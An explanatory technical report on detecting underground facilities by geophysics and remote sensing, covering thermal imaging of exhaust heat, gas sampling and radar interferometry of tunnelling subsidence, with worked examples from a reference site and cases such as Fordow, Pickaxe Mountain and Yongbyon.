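# Geophysical and remote-sensing methods for finding underground facilities

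## What does an underground facility reveal about itself?

An underground facility is a tunnel, bunker or excavated hall built to house people or equipment. Frozen-food companies have stored stock in old mines for decades because the temperature there hardly varies. Governments build underground because rock protects against bombs and hides what they are doing. The US military calls a facility protected by rock, soil or thick concrete a "hard and deeply buried target". According to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified about 10,000 of them in the territory of potential adversaries. The number of known targets with a strategic purpose, such as sheltering leaders or storing nuclear weapons, was growing by about 10% a year, mostly because American intelligence agencies were finding existing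 facilities they had not known about.

Geophysical methods measure properties of the ground, such as density or electrical conductivity. Surveyors look for anomalies, which are departures from what the surrounding geology would produce. Remote sensing observes the surface from aircraft and satellites. Oil companies, civil engineers and archaeologists routinely use many of these instruments. Armed forces and treaty inspectors have adopted them, and some proposals for verifying agreements on AI assume that these instruments would expose a hidden data center.

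*Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) works through the physics of the main methods and rates ten of them by how promising they are. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, requested the report from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense.

### The parts of a buried facility

Underground facilities are built either by tunnelling or by cut-and-cover, in which builders dig a pit, build in it and heap the earth back over the roof. In *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a study for the US Air War College, Sepp (2000) classed the vast majority of facilities as cut-and-cover, at depths of up to about 30 m. Tunnelled facilities are much deeper. The National Research Council put many command posts and missile tunnels at depths of 100 to 400 m, and a few in strong granite or limestone as deep as 700 m.

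The working space is a single hall or several halls connected by tunnels. The weight of the overburden, the rock and soil between the roof and the surface, limits how wide a hall can be. A MITRE Corporation study cited by Sepp set limits of about 12 m in width and 14 m in height under 610 m of overburden. People and machines enter through vertical shafts or through adits, which are horizontal or nearly horizontal tunnels into a hillside. An adit has to admit construction machinery, so Sepp considered a diameter of about 5 m reasonable.

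A facility's connections to the outside can also reveal it. It can run sealed off for a while, but according to Sepp this is the exception. In normal use it takes in electric power, water and fresh air, and gets rid of sewage and stale air. Where there are many machines, cooling matters as much as any of these, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which must leave by air, by water or through the rock. Most of these connections reach the surface, and a builder can disguise the outlets more easily than do without them.

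An outsider may see very little of all this. At Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, satellite pictures showed five tunnels, a large support building and a wide security perimeter. *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* (Cotovio and Lendon) gives an estimated depth of 80 to 90 m for the main halls.

The worked examples use an imagined facility, called the reference site. It is a hall 20 m wide, 15 m high and 200 m long, with its roof 100 m below the surface in rock of density 2.6 g/cm³, and it draws 10 MW of electricity. A larger variant, also imagined, draws 100 MW and spreads the machines over several halls. The depth is realistic. It is slightly more than the estimate for Fordow and is within the range suggested for Pickaxe Mountain, a site that Iran is tunnelling near its Natanz enrichment plant. PBS's *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe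 Mountain* reports that analysts in 2023 suggested a depth of 80 to 100 m there. The hall is wider than the MITRE limit, but it has only a sixth as much rock above it.

### The void, the digging and the operation

A signature is a measurable effect that someone can use to recognise a facility or a machine. Underground facilities have three kinds of signature, which come from the void itself, its excavation and the facility's operation.

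At the reference site, an air-filled hall replaces 60,000 m³ of rock, or about 156,000 tonnes, so gravity directly above it is slightly weaker. Air also conducts electricity and carries vibration differently from rock, so the hall disturbs electric currents and seismic waves that pass through the ground. Nobody can remove these effects without filling in the hall, but they are weak. The missing rock reduces gravity at the surface by less than one part in ten million, and ordinary variation in the rock from place to place can have an equally large effect.

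Digging is harder to overlook. The 156,000 tonnes of rock would fill a 20-tonne truck 7,800 times. Broken rock takes up perhaps 50% more room than solid rock, so the waste, called spoil, would cover three hectares to a depth of 3 m. Happer and colleagues list spoil heaps, adits and power lines among the telltale signs in satellite pictures. Boring machines and explosives shake the ground during the work, and the surface may sink a little as the overburden settles, sometimes for more than a year afterwards.

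Archived images preserve a record of construction after the work ends. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, drew attention to a tunnel site near Behjatabad in central Iran that had not been publicly identified before. Cook (2026) reported in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that the institute's analysts dated the first visible building work to December 2025 and a new access road to January 2026. The public therefore learned of the site about eleven months after work became visible, but still had a dated record of how it began.

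Operating a facility produces heat, vibration, magnetic fields around motors and cables, and effluent (the air, water, gas or particles it discharges). Some of these effects can be far stronger than any the void produces, but they depend on the machines running. Happer and colleagues reproduced a vibration record from a tunnel project in March 1995 in which the crew shut down the boring machine about 75 seconds after the start. Operators can also turn off a pump or fan if they know when a survey aircraft is due. Doing so interrupts work, which is a bigger problem for a facility that must run day and night than for a missile store. Still, detecting none of these effects on one night is rather weak evidence that a site has no machines, since they may just have been off.

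A searcher is therefore choosing between a faint effect that is always there and a stronger one that the other side controls.

### Knowing that it exists and knowing what it is

Establishing a facility's layout and purpose (characterization) is often harder than establishing that it exists (detection). Pickaxe Mountain illustrates this gap well, because nobody disputes that there are tunnels there.

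Rodgers, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran*, compared pictures from June and September 2025 and counted five tunnel entrances. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, used pictures from the same months and counted four. Rodgers thought that Iran had sped up the work since the American air strikes of June 2025, while Albright and colleagues saw no acceleration. Rodgers offered three explanations for the site: the centrifuge assembly hall that Iran had announced, a new home for uranium metal work, or a secret enrichment plant. A year later Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building activity than at any earlier point in the site's history. This is good evidence of effort, but it does not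 show which of Rodgers's explanations is correct.

Analysts can learn somewhat more by measuring the spoil and tracing the line of the tunnels, as Al Majalla's *Iran’s nuclear fortress in America’s crosshairs* describes for the same mountain. The volume of spoil indicates roughly how much space there is inside, but not how that space is divided. Sepp cites studies which found that an entrance tunnel 500 times as long as it is wide will absorb a bomb blast by its length alone. A tunnel about 5 m across would have to be 2.4 km long, and digging it would produce some 45,000 m³ of rock, three quarters as much as the whole reference hall. A heap of a given size could therefore come from a large hall with a short entrance tunnel or a much smaller hall with a long one.

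The long tunnel also makes the hall harder to locate. If an observer knows only where the entrance is, the hall could be anywhere within 2.4 km of it, an area of about 19 km². The reference hall would cover less than one four-thousandth of that area.

### Choosing a sensor

The National Academies' *Seeing into the Earth* separates passive investigations, which use fields already present in the ground, from active ones, which send in energy from a known source and measure how the ground alters it. A gravimeter, which measures the strength of gravity, is passive. A geophone, a vibration sensor planted in the soil, can be used passively to record the hum of a pump or actively to record echoes from a small explosion set off by the surveyor. Active surveys do not require machinery to be running inside the facility, but they are conspicuous, and Happer and colleagues found it difficult to imagine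 doing active seismic imaging in secret.

Distance matters as much. Standoff is the distance from which a sensor can work without access to the site, and Happer and colleagues counted a method as standoff only if it worked from more than 1 km away. A satellite qualifies, but a close-in sensor such as a geophone has to sit in the soil near the hall. The National Academies' *Methods of Characterization*, a chapter of the same book, gives the general rule that resolution improves as the instrument gets closer to the material. Searchers therefore rely on cueing, using one source of information to decide where to use a second, shorter-range sensor. For example, a survey team may use a satellite picture of a spoil heap to choose which hill to walk over.

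Detecting a facility depends on how much it contrasts with its surroundings in the property that the instrument measures, so a hall that hardly shows in one kind of survey may be plain in another. The chapter compares choosing a method to looking for a black cat in a dark coal bin, where the cat is nearly impossible to see but easy to tell from coal by touch.

### Signal, noise and false alarms

An instrument gives a reading whether or not there is a hall below it. The signal is the part of the reading that the hall causes. The rest is noise, which can come from wind, traffic, radio transmitters, buried pipes or the geology.

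Suppose that a surveyor divides a district 20 km on a side into 10,000 square plots, and that a hall lies under exactly one of them. Readings over the empty plots follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The hall adds 3 units to the reading over its plot. If the surveyor treats every reading above 2 as a find, the chance of detecting the hall is 84%, but about 230 empty plots will also exceed 2 by chance, and somebody has to check each of these false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the false alarms to about 13 and the chance of detecting the hall to 50%. With a threshold of 4, there will usually be no false alarms, but the surveyor will miss the hall five times out of six.

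A long recording averages out the effect of wind gusts, which reduces the scatter and makes an underground hall stand out better. It does not remove the effect of a natural cave, which gives the same reading every time. The same instrument on the same spot may never distinguish the cave from a hall, so the surveyor needs a second method that responds to a different property, or a drill.

For somebody looking for an underground facility, the facility's signature is a more useful starting point than the physics of the detection methods. Geophysicists usually classify their methods by physics. The *Review of geophysical data acquisition methods for underground feature detection* (2025), for instance, groups them by whether they rely on waves, electromagnetic fields or contrasts in density.

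| Family | Signature | Method that senses it |
|---|---|---|
| Void | Missing mass | Gravimeters; gravity gradiometers, which measure how gravity changes over a short distance; detectors for muons, the penetrating particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere |
| Void | Electrical contrast between hall and rock | Resistivity surveys, electromagnetic induction, ground-penetrating radar |
| Void | Reflection and bending of seismic waves | Seismic imaging |
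| Digging | Spoil, adits, new roads and fences | Comparison of optical or radar images from different dates |
| Digging | Sinking of the surface | Satellite radar interferometry (InSAR), which compares the phase of radar images |
| Digging | Vibration from boring and blasting | Geophones, laser vibrometers |
| Operation | Warm ground, vents and exhaust air | Thermal infrared imaging |
| Operation | Gases and particles in effluent | Spectroscopy, chemical sampling |
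| Operation | Vibration and sound of machinery | Geophones, microphones, laser vibrometers |
| Operation | Magnetic fields of machines and power lines | Magnetometers, induction coils |
| Operation | Pattern of electricity use | Current and voltage sensors on or near the supply line |

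## Does the heat or exhaust air of a buried facility show?

The reference site produces 10 MW of heat, as much as 5,000 two-kilowatt electric heaters running day and night, and the operator has to release it somewhere. Thermal infrared cameras, which measure the radiation that warm surfaces give off, could in principle detect it from orbit. Detection depends mostly on where the heat comes out, and the ground directly above a deep hall is a poor place to look.

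### Heat through the rock

Rock conducts heat slowly. Its thermal diffusivity (its conductivity divided by the heat a cubic metre stores per degree) is around 10⁻⁶ m²/s. Over a time t, warmth spreads roughly √(diffusivity × t), or about 6 m in one year and 18 m in ten. It would take about 300 years to cross the 100 m between the reference hall and the surface.

Even after centuries, an observer at the surface would see very little of the heat conducted through the rock. If the operator keeps the walls 20 kelvin (K), or 20 °C, warmer than the natural rock, typical rock would absorb about 100 kW after a year, or 1% of the heat the machines produce, and less as the nearby rock warmed up. Once the flow had settled, the ground above the hall would receive at most 0.3 W/m², compared with up to 1,000 W/m² from midday sunshine, and would warm by a few hundredths of a degree. The builder could not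 store all the heat underground, because a single year's output would warm the first 6 m of rock around the hall by more than 1,000 K.

Warmth from a shallow bunker under 3 m of soil reaches the surface in three or four months and could keep the ground there about 1 K warmer than its surroundings. Snow may melt there first. From a facility as deep as the reference site, though, about 99% of the heat has to leave by air or water.

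### Heat carried out by air

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1,200 joules for each kelvin it warms. If air leaves the hall 15 K warmer than it entered, removing 10 MW of heat takes about 550 m³ of air per second, enough to replace all the air in the empty hall in under two minutes. At 10 m/s, the exhaust needs an opening of 55 m², equivalent to nearly three tunnels 5 m in diameter, and the intake needs an opening of the same size. The 100 MW variant would need 28 exhaust tunnels. Letting the air warm by 30 K would halve the number of tunnels, if the equipment could tolerate the heat.

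A builder is unlikely to move so much air through rock, because water holds about 3,500 times as much heat per cubic metre.

 With water that warms by 10 K, 240 litres a second would do the same job through a pipe about 40 cm across.

The pipe can lead to coolers on the surface, some distance from the hall. They still have to release 10 MW into the open air, and they are conspicuous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the cooling towers of large data centers as rectangular clusters with big circular fan openings, which analysts can identify in ordinary images with 50 cm resolution. Evaporative cooling towers would also turn about 350 tonnes of water a day into vapour at the reference site. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*,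 used declassified American spy-satellite images to show that a satellite with 1 m resolution could detect the vapour plumes of large cooling towers. A 10 MW plant would make a much smaller plume, which might be invisible on a warm, dry day.

### What a thermal satellite records

A surface at ordinary temperatures radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres (µm), in the long-wave infrared band. Thermal satellites use either this band or the mid-wave band, at about 3 to 5 µm, because clear air lets much of the radiation through in both. Clear exhaust air absorbs little radiation at most of these wavelengths and therefore emits little, so the camera mainly records the grille, walls and ground that the exhaust has warmed.

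At 300 K, a surface emits about one-thirteenth as much at 4 µm as at 11 µm, but its emission rises by 4% for each kelvin of warming at 4 µm, against 1.5% at 11 µm. A telescope of a given size can also produce a sharper image at 4 µm, though reflected sunlight contaminates the signal there by day. At both wavelengths, bare metal emits weakly and can look much colder than it is.

Time of day matters more than the choice of band. On a summer afternoon, bare ground can be 20 K hotter than the air above it, so a vent blowing air 15 K above the outside temperature may look no warmer than the hillside. Before dawn, the ground has cooled and the same vent stands out. Comparing day and night images therefore helps to distinguish machinery, which stays warm, from sun-heated rock.

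The longest public record comes from Landsat, the US government's series of Earth-observation satellites. NASA's *Thermal Infrared Sensor* gives the current instrument's pixel size as 100 m and its repeat time as 16 days. Two satellites carry versions of it, and they pass eight days apart, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). *Instrument*, an entry in the satellite catalogue of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), gives the noise as 0.4 K for a surface at 300 K.

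Commercial satellites now take much sharper thermal pictures. The German company constellr launched SkyBee-1 and SkyBee-2 in 2025, and the European Space Agency (ESA) lists 30 m pixels and a revisit every day and a half, by day or night. The British company SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, was launched in June 2023 but worked only until that December, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. HotSat-2 followed in March 2026 and began commercial operations on 29 June, with 3.5 m pixels and video clips of up to 60 seconds, according to SatNews (2026). By 7 December the company had released the first pictures from a third satellite, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). SatVu wants ten or more satellites in orbit within two to three years of mid-2026, which it expects to allow up to 20 images a day of important sites.

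Whether the reference site's exhaust is visible depends largely on pixel size. The exhaust opening is 55 m², faces the sky and is 15 K warmer than the ground around it. A pixel records roughly the average over the area it covers, so a large pixel averages the vent with cold hillside, which makes the vent stand out less.

| Satellites | Band | Pixel | Warming of the pixel that contains the vent |
|---|---|---|---|
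| Landsat 8 and 9 | Long-wave | 100 m | 0.08 K |
| SkyBee-1 and -2 | Long-wave | 30 m | 0.9 K |
| HotSat-2 | Mid-wave | 3.5 m | 15 K, across about four pixels |

Landsat would miss the vent because the warming is a fifth of the instrument's noise. SkyBee's detectors could easily register 0.9 K, because constellr's *Trusted Thermal Measurement. Proven in Orbit* gives a sensitivity of 0.05 to 0.15 K. But neighbouring patches of rock, grass and soil often differ by more than 0.9 K, so an analyst would need repeated images to notice that one patch never cools. HotSat-2 should show the vent plainly on a clear night. All these figures assume that the opening faces upwards. If the exhaust leaves through an adit in a cliff, much less of the warm surface is visible from above.

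Cloud blocks both bands. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017), a study of the country's main nuclear complex, had 19 Landsat images from a ten-month period. Seven were too cloudy to use, and none were taken at night.

### Heat carried out by water

Discharging the heat into a river removes the need for surface coolers but leaves a patch of warm water at the outlet, which may be small. Once mixed through a river carrying 50 m³/s, the reference site's 10 MW would warm the water by only 0.05 K, and the 100 MW variant would warm it by 0.5 K. An observer therefore has to detect the warm water near the outlet, before it mixes.

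*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) works through the same problem for data centres on the seabed. It estimates the temperature rise by dividing the heat output by the product of the heat capacity of a cubic metre of water, the speed of the current, the width of the heated stream and the depth over which it mixes. In nearly still water, 150 MW spread over a width of 300 m gave a rise of 0.7 K if the heat mixed through 35 m of water, and 2.4 K if it stayed in the top 10 m. Sea-surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 K even in the steadier ocean basins. At 10 MW, the larger rise falls to 0.16 K, which is too small to distinguish from that variation.

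A concentrated discharge at the surface is far easier to find. Teague and colleagues cite Korean researchers who used satellite infrared pictures to follow warm water from the Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km. That plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW, so that range is a poor guide to a site several hundred times smaller. HotSat-2 takes sharper pictures, but Teague and colleagues note that it works in the mid-wave band, while measuring the absolute temperature of the sea requires two long-wave channels, near 11 and 12 µm, to correct for water vapour in the air. HotSat-2 can still show that one patch of water is warmer than the next, which is often enough.

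An aquifer, a layer of rock or sediment that holds groundwater, hides heat better than a river. Heat from warm water injected 50 m down would take about 80 years to reach the surface by conduction alone. However, the aquifer must be able to accept 240 litres a second, and the warm zone keeps growing. In a layer 20 m thick, a year's heat would warm about 0.6 km² by 10 K. Warmer water in neighbouring wells and springs might then reveal the facility even if a satellite could not detect it.

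### Judging whether a plant is running

Yongbyon is the best public test of thermal imagery, because analysts have watched it for years and can compare the heat with other evidence. Its older reactor, called the 5 MWe reactor after its nominal electrical output, produces about 20 to 25 MW of heat at full power, only about twice as much as the reference site. Most of that heat leaves in cooling water piped to a river.

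Warm water discharged from the Yongbyon reactor has been a fairly dependable sign that it is running. In early 2022, Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river and concluded that the reactor was operating (*Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*). The HotSat-1 satellite later recorded a change from idle to running. In SatVu's *Use case*, an image from 28 October 2023 shows little heat where a working site should have some. Haze blurred the 17 November image, but those from 23 November and 6 December show warm outflows and heat over both the old reactor and a newer one.

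Heat from buildings is harder to interpret. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) reported concentrated heat in spring 2016, but not in the same months of 2015, at the laboratory that separates plutonium from spent fuel. This fitted other reports of a separation campaign. The reactor showed no such change, consistent with ordinary satellite pictures that suggested it was idle or nearly so. However, Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* compared two years of Landsat pictures with known operations and found that the heat patterns at the laboratory and the centrifuge plant matched only occasionally. Heating a building for its staff can look much like running the process inside it. Beyond Parallel also found that, on a day in July 2023 when the reactor was known to be operating, the strongest heat signal in the area came from a foundry next door.

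North Korea may also have learned to hide the reactor building's heat. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* reported that the building looked unusually cold after renovation, and suggested that new cladding on the roof and walls was blocking its heat. Insulation can change which surfaces get warm, but a running reactor must still release its heat somewhere. Cooling water near the shore was still warmer, at 8°C. In a later winter picture, described in Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, the reactor area looked colder than the frozen river, but ice had melted at the discharge point.

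Plants that use a great deal of electricity are a closer comparison for a hall full of machines. Gaseous-diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers, could draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Zhang and von Hippel showed that even Landsat-5's coarse thermal images revealed the warm roofs of large plants in operation. Bernstein (2001) then studied one of them, the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, in more detail in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*. The machines in these plants were directly under the roofs that the satellites photographed, whereas a hall under 100 m of rock has no warm roof to photograph.

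HotSat-2's early pictures suggest that sharper thermal images may show whether a plant is running and how hard. The satellite photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026, and SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that the heat showed the plant at work two days before the government announced the refinery's first products. The announcement is a useful check on that reading. SatVu, which is selling the service, also judged that a gas plant in Australia was running at 50% of capacity, but it published no operating data to compare with the picture.

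None of these plants is underground, and the analysts already knew where each one was. The Yongbyon results support using thermal images to check a suspected outlet, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could find an unknown vent in a mountain range, where hot springs, mines and factories also give off heat.

### Watching the exhaust from the ground

An observer on the ground can look for the exhaust air itself. Warm air bends light slightly less than cold air does, so the scenery behind a turbulent plume appears to shimmer. Happer and colleagues estimated the angle through which a plume deflects light as

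θ ≈ (n − 1) × (ΔT/T) × (ΔZ/ΔX)

Here n is the refractive index of air, ΔT is the plume's excess temperature and T is the absolute temperature. ΔZ is the plume's thickness along the line of sight, and ΔX is the width of the edge over which the temperature falls to that of the surrounding air. For a plume 3 m thick and 30 K warmer than the surrounding air, with an edge 0.3 m wide, they calculated an angle of 0.001 radians. They took n − 1 as 0.001, which is about three and a half times too high for air, so the angle should be nearer 0.0003 radians.

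The deflection still has to exceed the telescope's resolution limit. Happer and colleagues imagined an observer with a 6 cm lens standing 3 km from the vent, with scenery 7 km behind the vent. With their inputs, the background appears to move by 70 times the resolution limit. The figure drops to about 20 with the right value for air, and to about 10 with the reference site's cooler exhaust, which is still easy to see.

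The method does not work from above. The apparent movement grows with the distance between the plume and the background, and for an aircraft looking down, that distance is only the few metres to the ground. With the same lens 3 km overhead and the plume 3 m above the soil, the shift is about 0.03 of the resolution limit. The observer therefore needs a view from near ground level with distant scenery behind the vent, which may not be possible if the vent is at the foot of a cliff. Sun-warmed ground also produces shimmer. The calculation suggests the method is cheap and fairly promising for watching one known hillside, but it is not a field test.

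### Gases and particles

Warm exhaust air shows that something is running, and the gases and particles in it may show what. Each kind of molecule absorbs and emits infrared at its own set of wavelengths, so a spectrometer aimed through a plume can identify a gas from a distance. The gas reduces the light received at those wavelengths if the background is warmer than the plume and adds to it if the background is colder. If they are at the same temperature, the gas is nearly invisible. The instrument measures the total amount of gas along the line of sight, so a thin, concentrated plume and a thick, dilute one can give the same reading.

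Happer and colleagues considered spectroscopy from aircraft or satellites a promising way to detect solvents from chemical weapons work or plutonium separation. They recommended instruments that check for a molecule's whole pattern of spectral lines at once, since no single line carries much of the signal. They also proposed looking for fluorescent contamination on the ground. The Sun's atmosphere absorbs certain wavelengths, leaving narrow dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, and a fluorescing material partly fills them in. They calculated that a satellite 200 km up with a 1 m telescope could detect 250,000 of these fluorescence photons a second from one square metre, if the material there intercepted 1% of the sunlight and turned it into fluorescence. That assumption is generous, and they noted that hardly anyone had tried the technique. They advised DARPA to begin with preliminary studies.

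The ventilation air that carries off the heat also dilutes everything else in the exhaust, making it harder to detect. At the reference site, solvent leaking at one gram a second would mix with 550 m³ of air each second and leave the vent at about 2 milligrams per cubic metre. In a steady 5 m/s wind with ordinary turbulence, the concentration 1 km downwind would be about 60 times lower.

A facility that makes its own electricity is easier to find this way. Diesel generators producing 10 MW emit about 2 kg of carbon dioxide a second. In the same wind, that adds roughly 30 parts per million to the air 1 km away and about 1 part per million at 10 km. The natural background is over 400 parts per million and can vary by tens of parts per million between day and night as plants take up and release the gas. Comparing upwind and downwind air over a few nights might therefore be enough to detect the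 generators from 1 km away. At 10 km, investigators would probably need to measure soot or nitrogen oxides instead.

Sampling can identify substances that are too dilute for a remote spectrometer, because a filter or absorbent collects material for hours before a laboratory analyses it. Nuclear test ban inspectors use a similar method for radioactive gases. However, the sampler must be placed where the exhaust will reach it, and it collects nothing from a vent if it sits upwind. Happer and colleagues did not count chemical sensors as a standoff method.

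## Can radar satellites detect tunnelling from ground movement?

Tunnelling usually lowers the ground above it by between a fraction of a millimetre and several centimetres. Satellite radar interferometry (InSAR) can measure movements of a few millimetres, at night and through cloud, and engineers often use it to monitor the ground over tunnels they are building. It is much less reliable for finding a tunnel the analyst doesn't already know about, especially one in hard rock.

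### From phase to millimetres

A radar satellite sends microwave pulses and records the strength and phase of the echo from each patch of ground. The phase is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. The phase in a single image means very little, because each pixel contains many reflectors whose echoes combine more or less at random. If the satellite later returns to nearly the same position and the reflectors have not changed, the random part is the same in both images and cancels when an analyst subtracts one image's phase from the other's. Once the analyst corrects for the shape of the terrain, the remaining difference depends mainly on how far the ground has moved towards or away from the satellite.

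Reinders, Hanssen and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented satellite InSAR for assessing short-term and long-term surface deformation*, give the relation in a form equivalent to

Δφ = 4πD/λ

Here Δφ is the phase difference in radians, D is the movement along the line of sight and λ is the wavelength. A movement of D changes the wave's path by 2D, because the wave travels out and back. The European Sentinel-1 satellites use a wavelength of 56 mm, so a movement of 28 mm shifts the phase by a full cycle. A full cycle appears on a colour map as one band, or fringe. Satellites with a 31 mm wavelength produce a fringe for every 15.5 mm of movement.

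Because the phase repeats, a phase change of a quarter of a cycle on Sentinel-1 could mean 7 mm of sinking, 35 mm of sinking or 21 mm of uplift. Software normally chooses between these by assuming the ground moves less than half a fringe from one image to the next. If it moves more than that, the answer can be wrong by a whole fringe.

The subtraction also fails if the reflectors change. Coherence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the echoes in a small block of pixels match between two images. Buildings and bare rock can stay coherent for years, but a ploughed field may lose coherence between one pass and the next, leaving only noise.

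Water vapour causes a different error by slowing the radar wave, so damp air can look like sinking ground. *New Ground Truth Capability from InSAR Time Series Analysis* (Buckley, Vincent and Yang, 2005) reports work funded by the US government's nuclear non-proliferation programme. The researchers gathered 31 images of London, discarded four because of atmospheric errors, and built the rest into a time series, a record of movement at each date. This helps distinguish settlement from atmospheric errors, because settlement remains while the weather changes between passes. At Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, they suspected ground movement in an image from July 1996, seven weeks after an underground test, but that image had severe atmospheric errors. The movement was still visible in a much cleaner image from April 1997.

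Averaging has a similar effect. Suppose each image has an independent error of 5 mm at the point of interest. The average of 30 images taken after the digging, minus the average of 30 taken before it, has an error of 5 × √(2/30), or 1.3 mm. At one image every six days, collecting all 60 takes about a year.

### How far the ground sinks

In soft ground, a tunnelling crew nearly always removes slightly more soil than the finished tunnel occupies. Volume loss is this extra volume as a percentage of the tunnel's volume. Soil squeezes in at the working face and into the gap around the lining, and the ground above sinks. Clay can go on settling for years as water drains out of it.

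Engineers usually describe the dip across a long tunnel with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

S(y) = S_max exp(−y²/2i²), where S_max = V_L A / (i√(2π))

S is the settlement at a horizontal distance y from the tunnel's centreline, A is the tunnel's cross-sectional area and V_L is the volume loss as a fraction. The half-width i is the distance from the centreline to the steepest part of the dip. The formula assumes the dip at the surface has the same volume as the ground lost around the tunnel. A deeper tunnel spreads that volume more widely, so the dip is shallower.

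The reference hall has a cross-section of 300 m² and is centred about 107 m down. If i is half that depth, a common choice for clay, the surface sinks by 2 mm at a volume loss of 0.1% and by 22 mm at 1%. Reinders and colleagues used 0.5% for a modern tunnelling machine, which would give 11 mm here. The dip would be about 270 m across. Because the hall is only 200 m long, the maximum sinking would be about 6% less than the formula gives.

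Happer and colleagues were more optimistic about detecting settlement. Their example was a tunnel at Willington Quay in north-east England, 4.25 m in diameter and 13.4 m deep in soft clay, where the ground had sunk 2.2 cm after 23 days and 8 cm after 504 days. With i at half the depth, those figures correspond to volume losses of about 2.6% and 9.5%, and they took roughly 10% as typical of pipeline tunnels. At the reference site, 10% would produce a dip of 22 cm, which any radar satellite could measure. But 10% is 20 times the volume loss of a modern tunnelling machine, and a shallow tunnel in soft clay is a poor guide to a deep hall.

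The formula was derived from measurements in soil, so hard rock may settle much less than it predicts, because strong rock can span an opening like an arch. For a rock stiffness of 20 gigapascals, which is reasonable for sound rock, elastic theory suggests that the walls of a circular tunnel with the same cross-sectional area as the hall would move inwards by only about 2 mm. The volume loss would be about 0.03%, and the surface would sink by less than a millimetre, probably too little for InSAR to detect.

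Yet some tunnels in hard rock have caused several centimetres of settlement by draining water from the rock. Water pressure holds cracks slightly open, and they close a little when they drain. *Surface subsidence and uplift above a headrace tunnel in metamorphic basement rocks* (Strozzi, Delaloye and colleagues, 2011) describes a tunnel in the Swiss Alps that carries water to a power station. Radar images showed that the ground sank by about 4 cm at two places where water was draining from the rock 200 to 400 m below the surface. At one of them, the dip followed the line of the tunnel. The ground rose again by about 1 cm after the builders lined the tunnel.

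The Gotthard Base Tunnel, a 57 km railway tunnel also in the Swiss Alps, had a similar effect. Strozzi, Caduff and colleagues (2017), in *Widespread surface subsidence measured with satellite SAR interferometry*, found that villages and thinly vegetated slopes above it sank by 1 to 12 mm a year between 2003 and 2010. Radar images from 1992 to 2000 had shown no movement there. *Groundwater drainage-induced rock mass deformation during the Gotthard Base Tunnel excavation* (2022) reports that the tunnel is up to 2.5 km deep and that the surface moved by as much as 10 cm in total.

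Depth alone therefore does not rule out detection. But a 57 km tunnel drains far more rock than a 200 m hall, and a hall above the water table has little water to drain. The reference site could produce a detectable dip in the ground if the mountain is wet, but almost none if it is dry.

### Measurements over known sites

Amsterdam's North/South metro line is a good test of radar accuracy because surveyors also measured the street from the ground. Its twin tunnels are 6.5 m in diameter and 18 to 32 m deep in the stretch that Reinders and colleagues studied. At one crossing, the radar phase was consistent with uplift, 8 mm of settlement or more than 20 mm. Reinders and colleagues chose 8 mm because they had predicted 10 mm of settlement from the tunnelling, give or take 5 mm. The ground survey agreed well with their choice, but someone who did not know about the tunnel could not have made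 that prediction. This ambiguity would be a smaller problem at the reference site, where digging would take months and the ground would move very little between images.

Agreement was looser in Naples. Della Ragione, Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Volume Loss Assessment with MT-InSAR during Tunnel Construction*, compared radar measurements over a new metro tunnel with the expected settlement. In nine comparisons, 53% to 79% of the radar points fell within the expected range.

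City buildings make these measurements easier because they reflect radar strongly and rarely change. Macchiarulo, Milillo and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated InSAR monitoring and structural assessment*, graded the damage to 858 buildings along 8 km of London's Crossrail tunnels. In Amsterdam, almost every building gave usable measurement points, but the street directly over the tunnel gave few because construction and other activity kept changing its surface.

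Nuclear test sites are more remote, and the rock there is often hard. *New signatures of underground nuclear tests revealed by satellite radar interferometry* (Vincent, Larsen and colleagues, 2003) reports dips of one to several centimetres, a kilometre or more across, at the Nevada Test Site, even where a test had left no crater. Perkins reported in *Science News* that one area 2 km long, which included the sites of five tests, sank by about 8 cm between April 1992 and June 1993. According to Foxall's *Modeling Collapse Chimney and Spall Zone Settlement*, all the sinking linked to one of these tests, Junction, came in the months after the explosion, so images taken after an event can still be useful. However, an explosion disturbs the ground far more than careful digging does, because it shatters a great deal of rock and leaves a cavity that may collapse.

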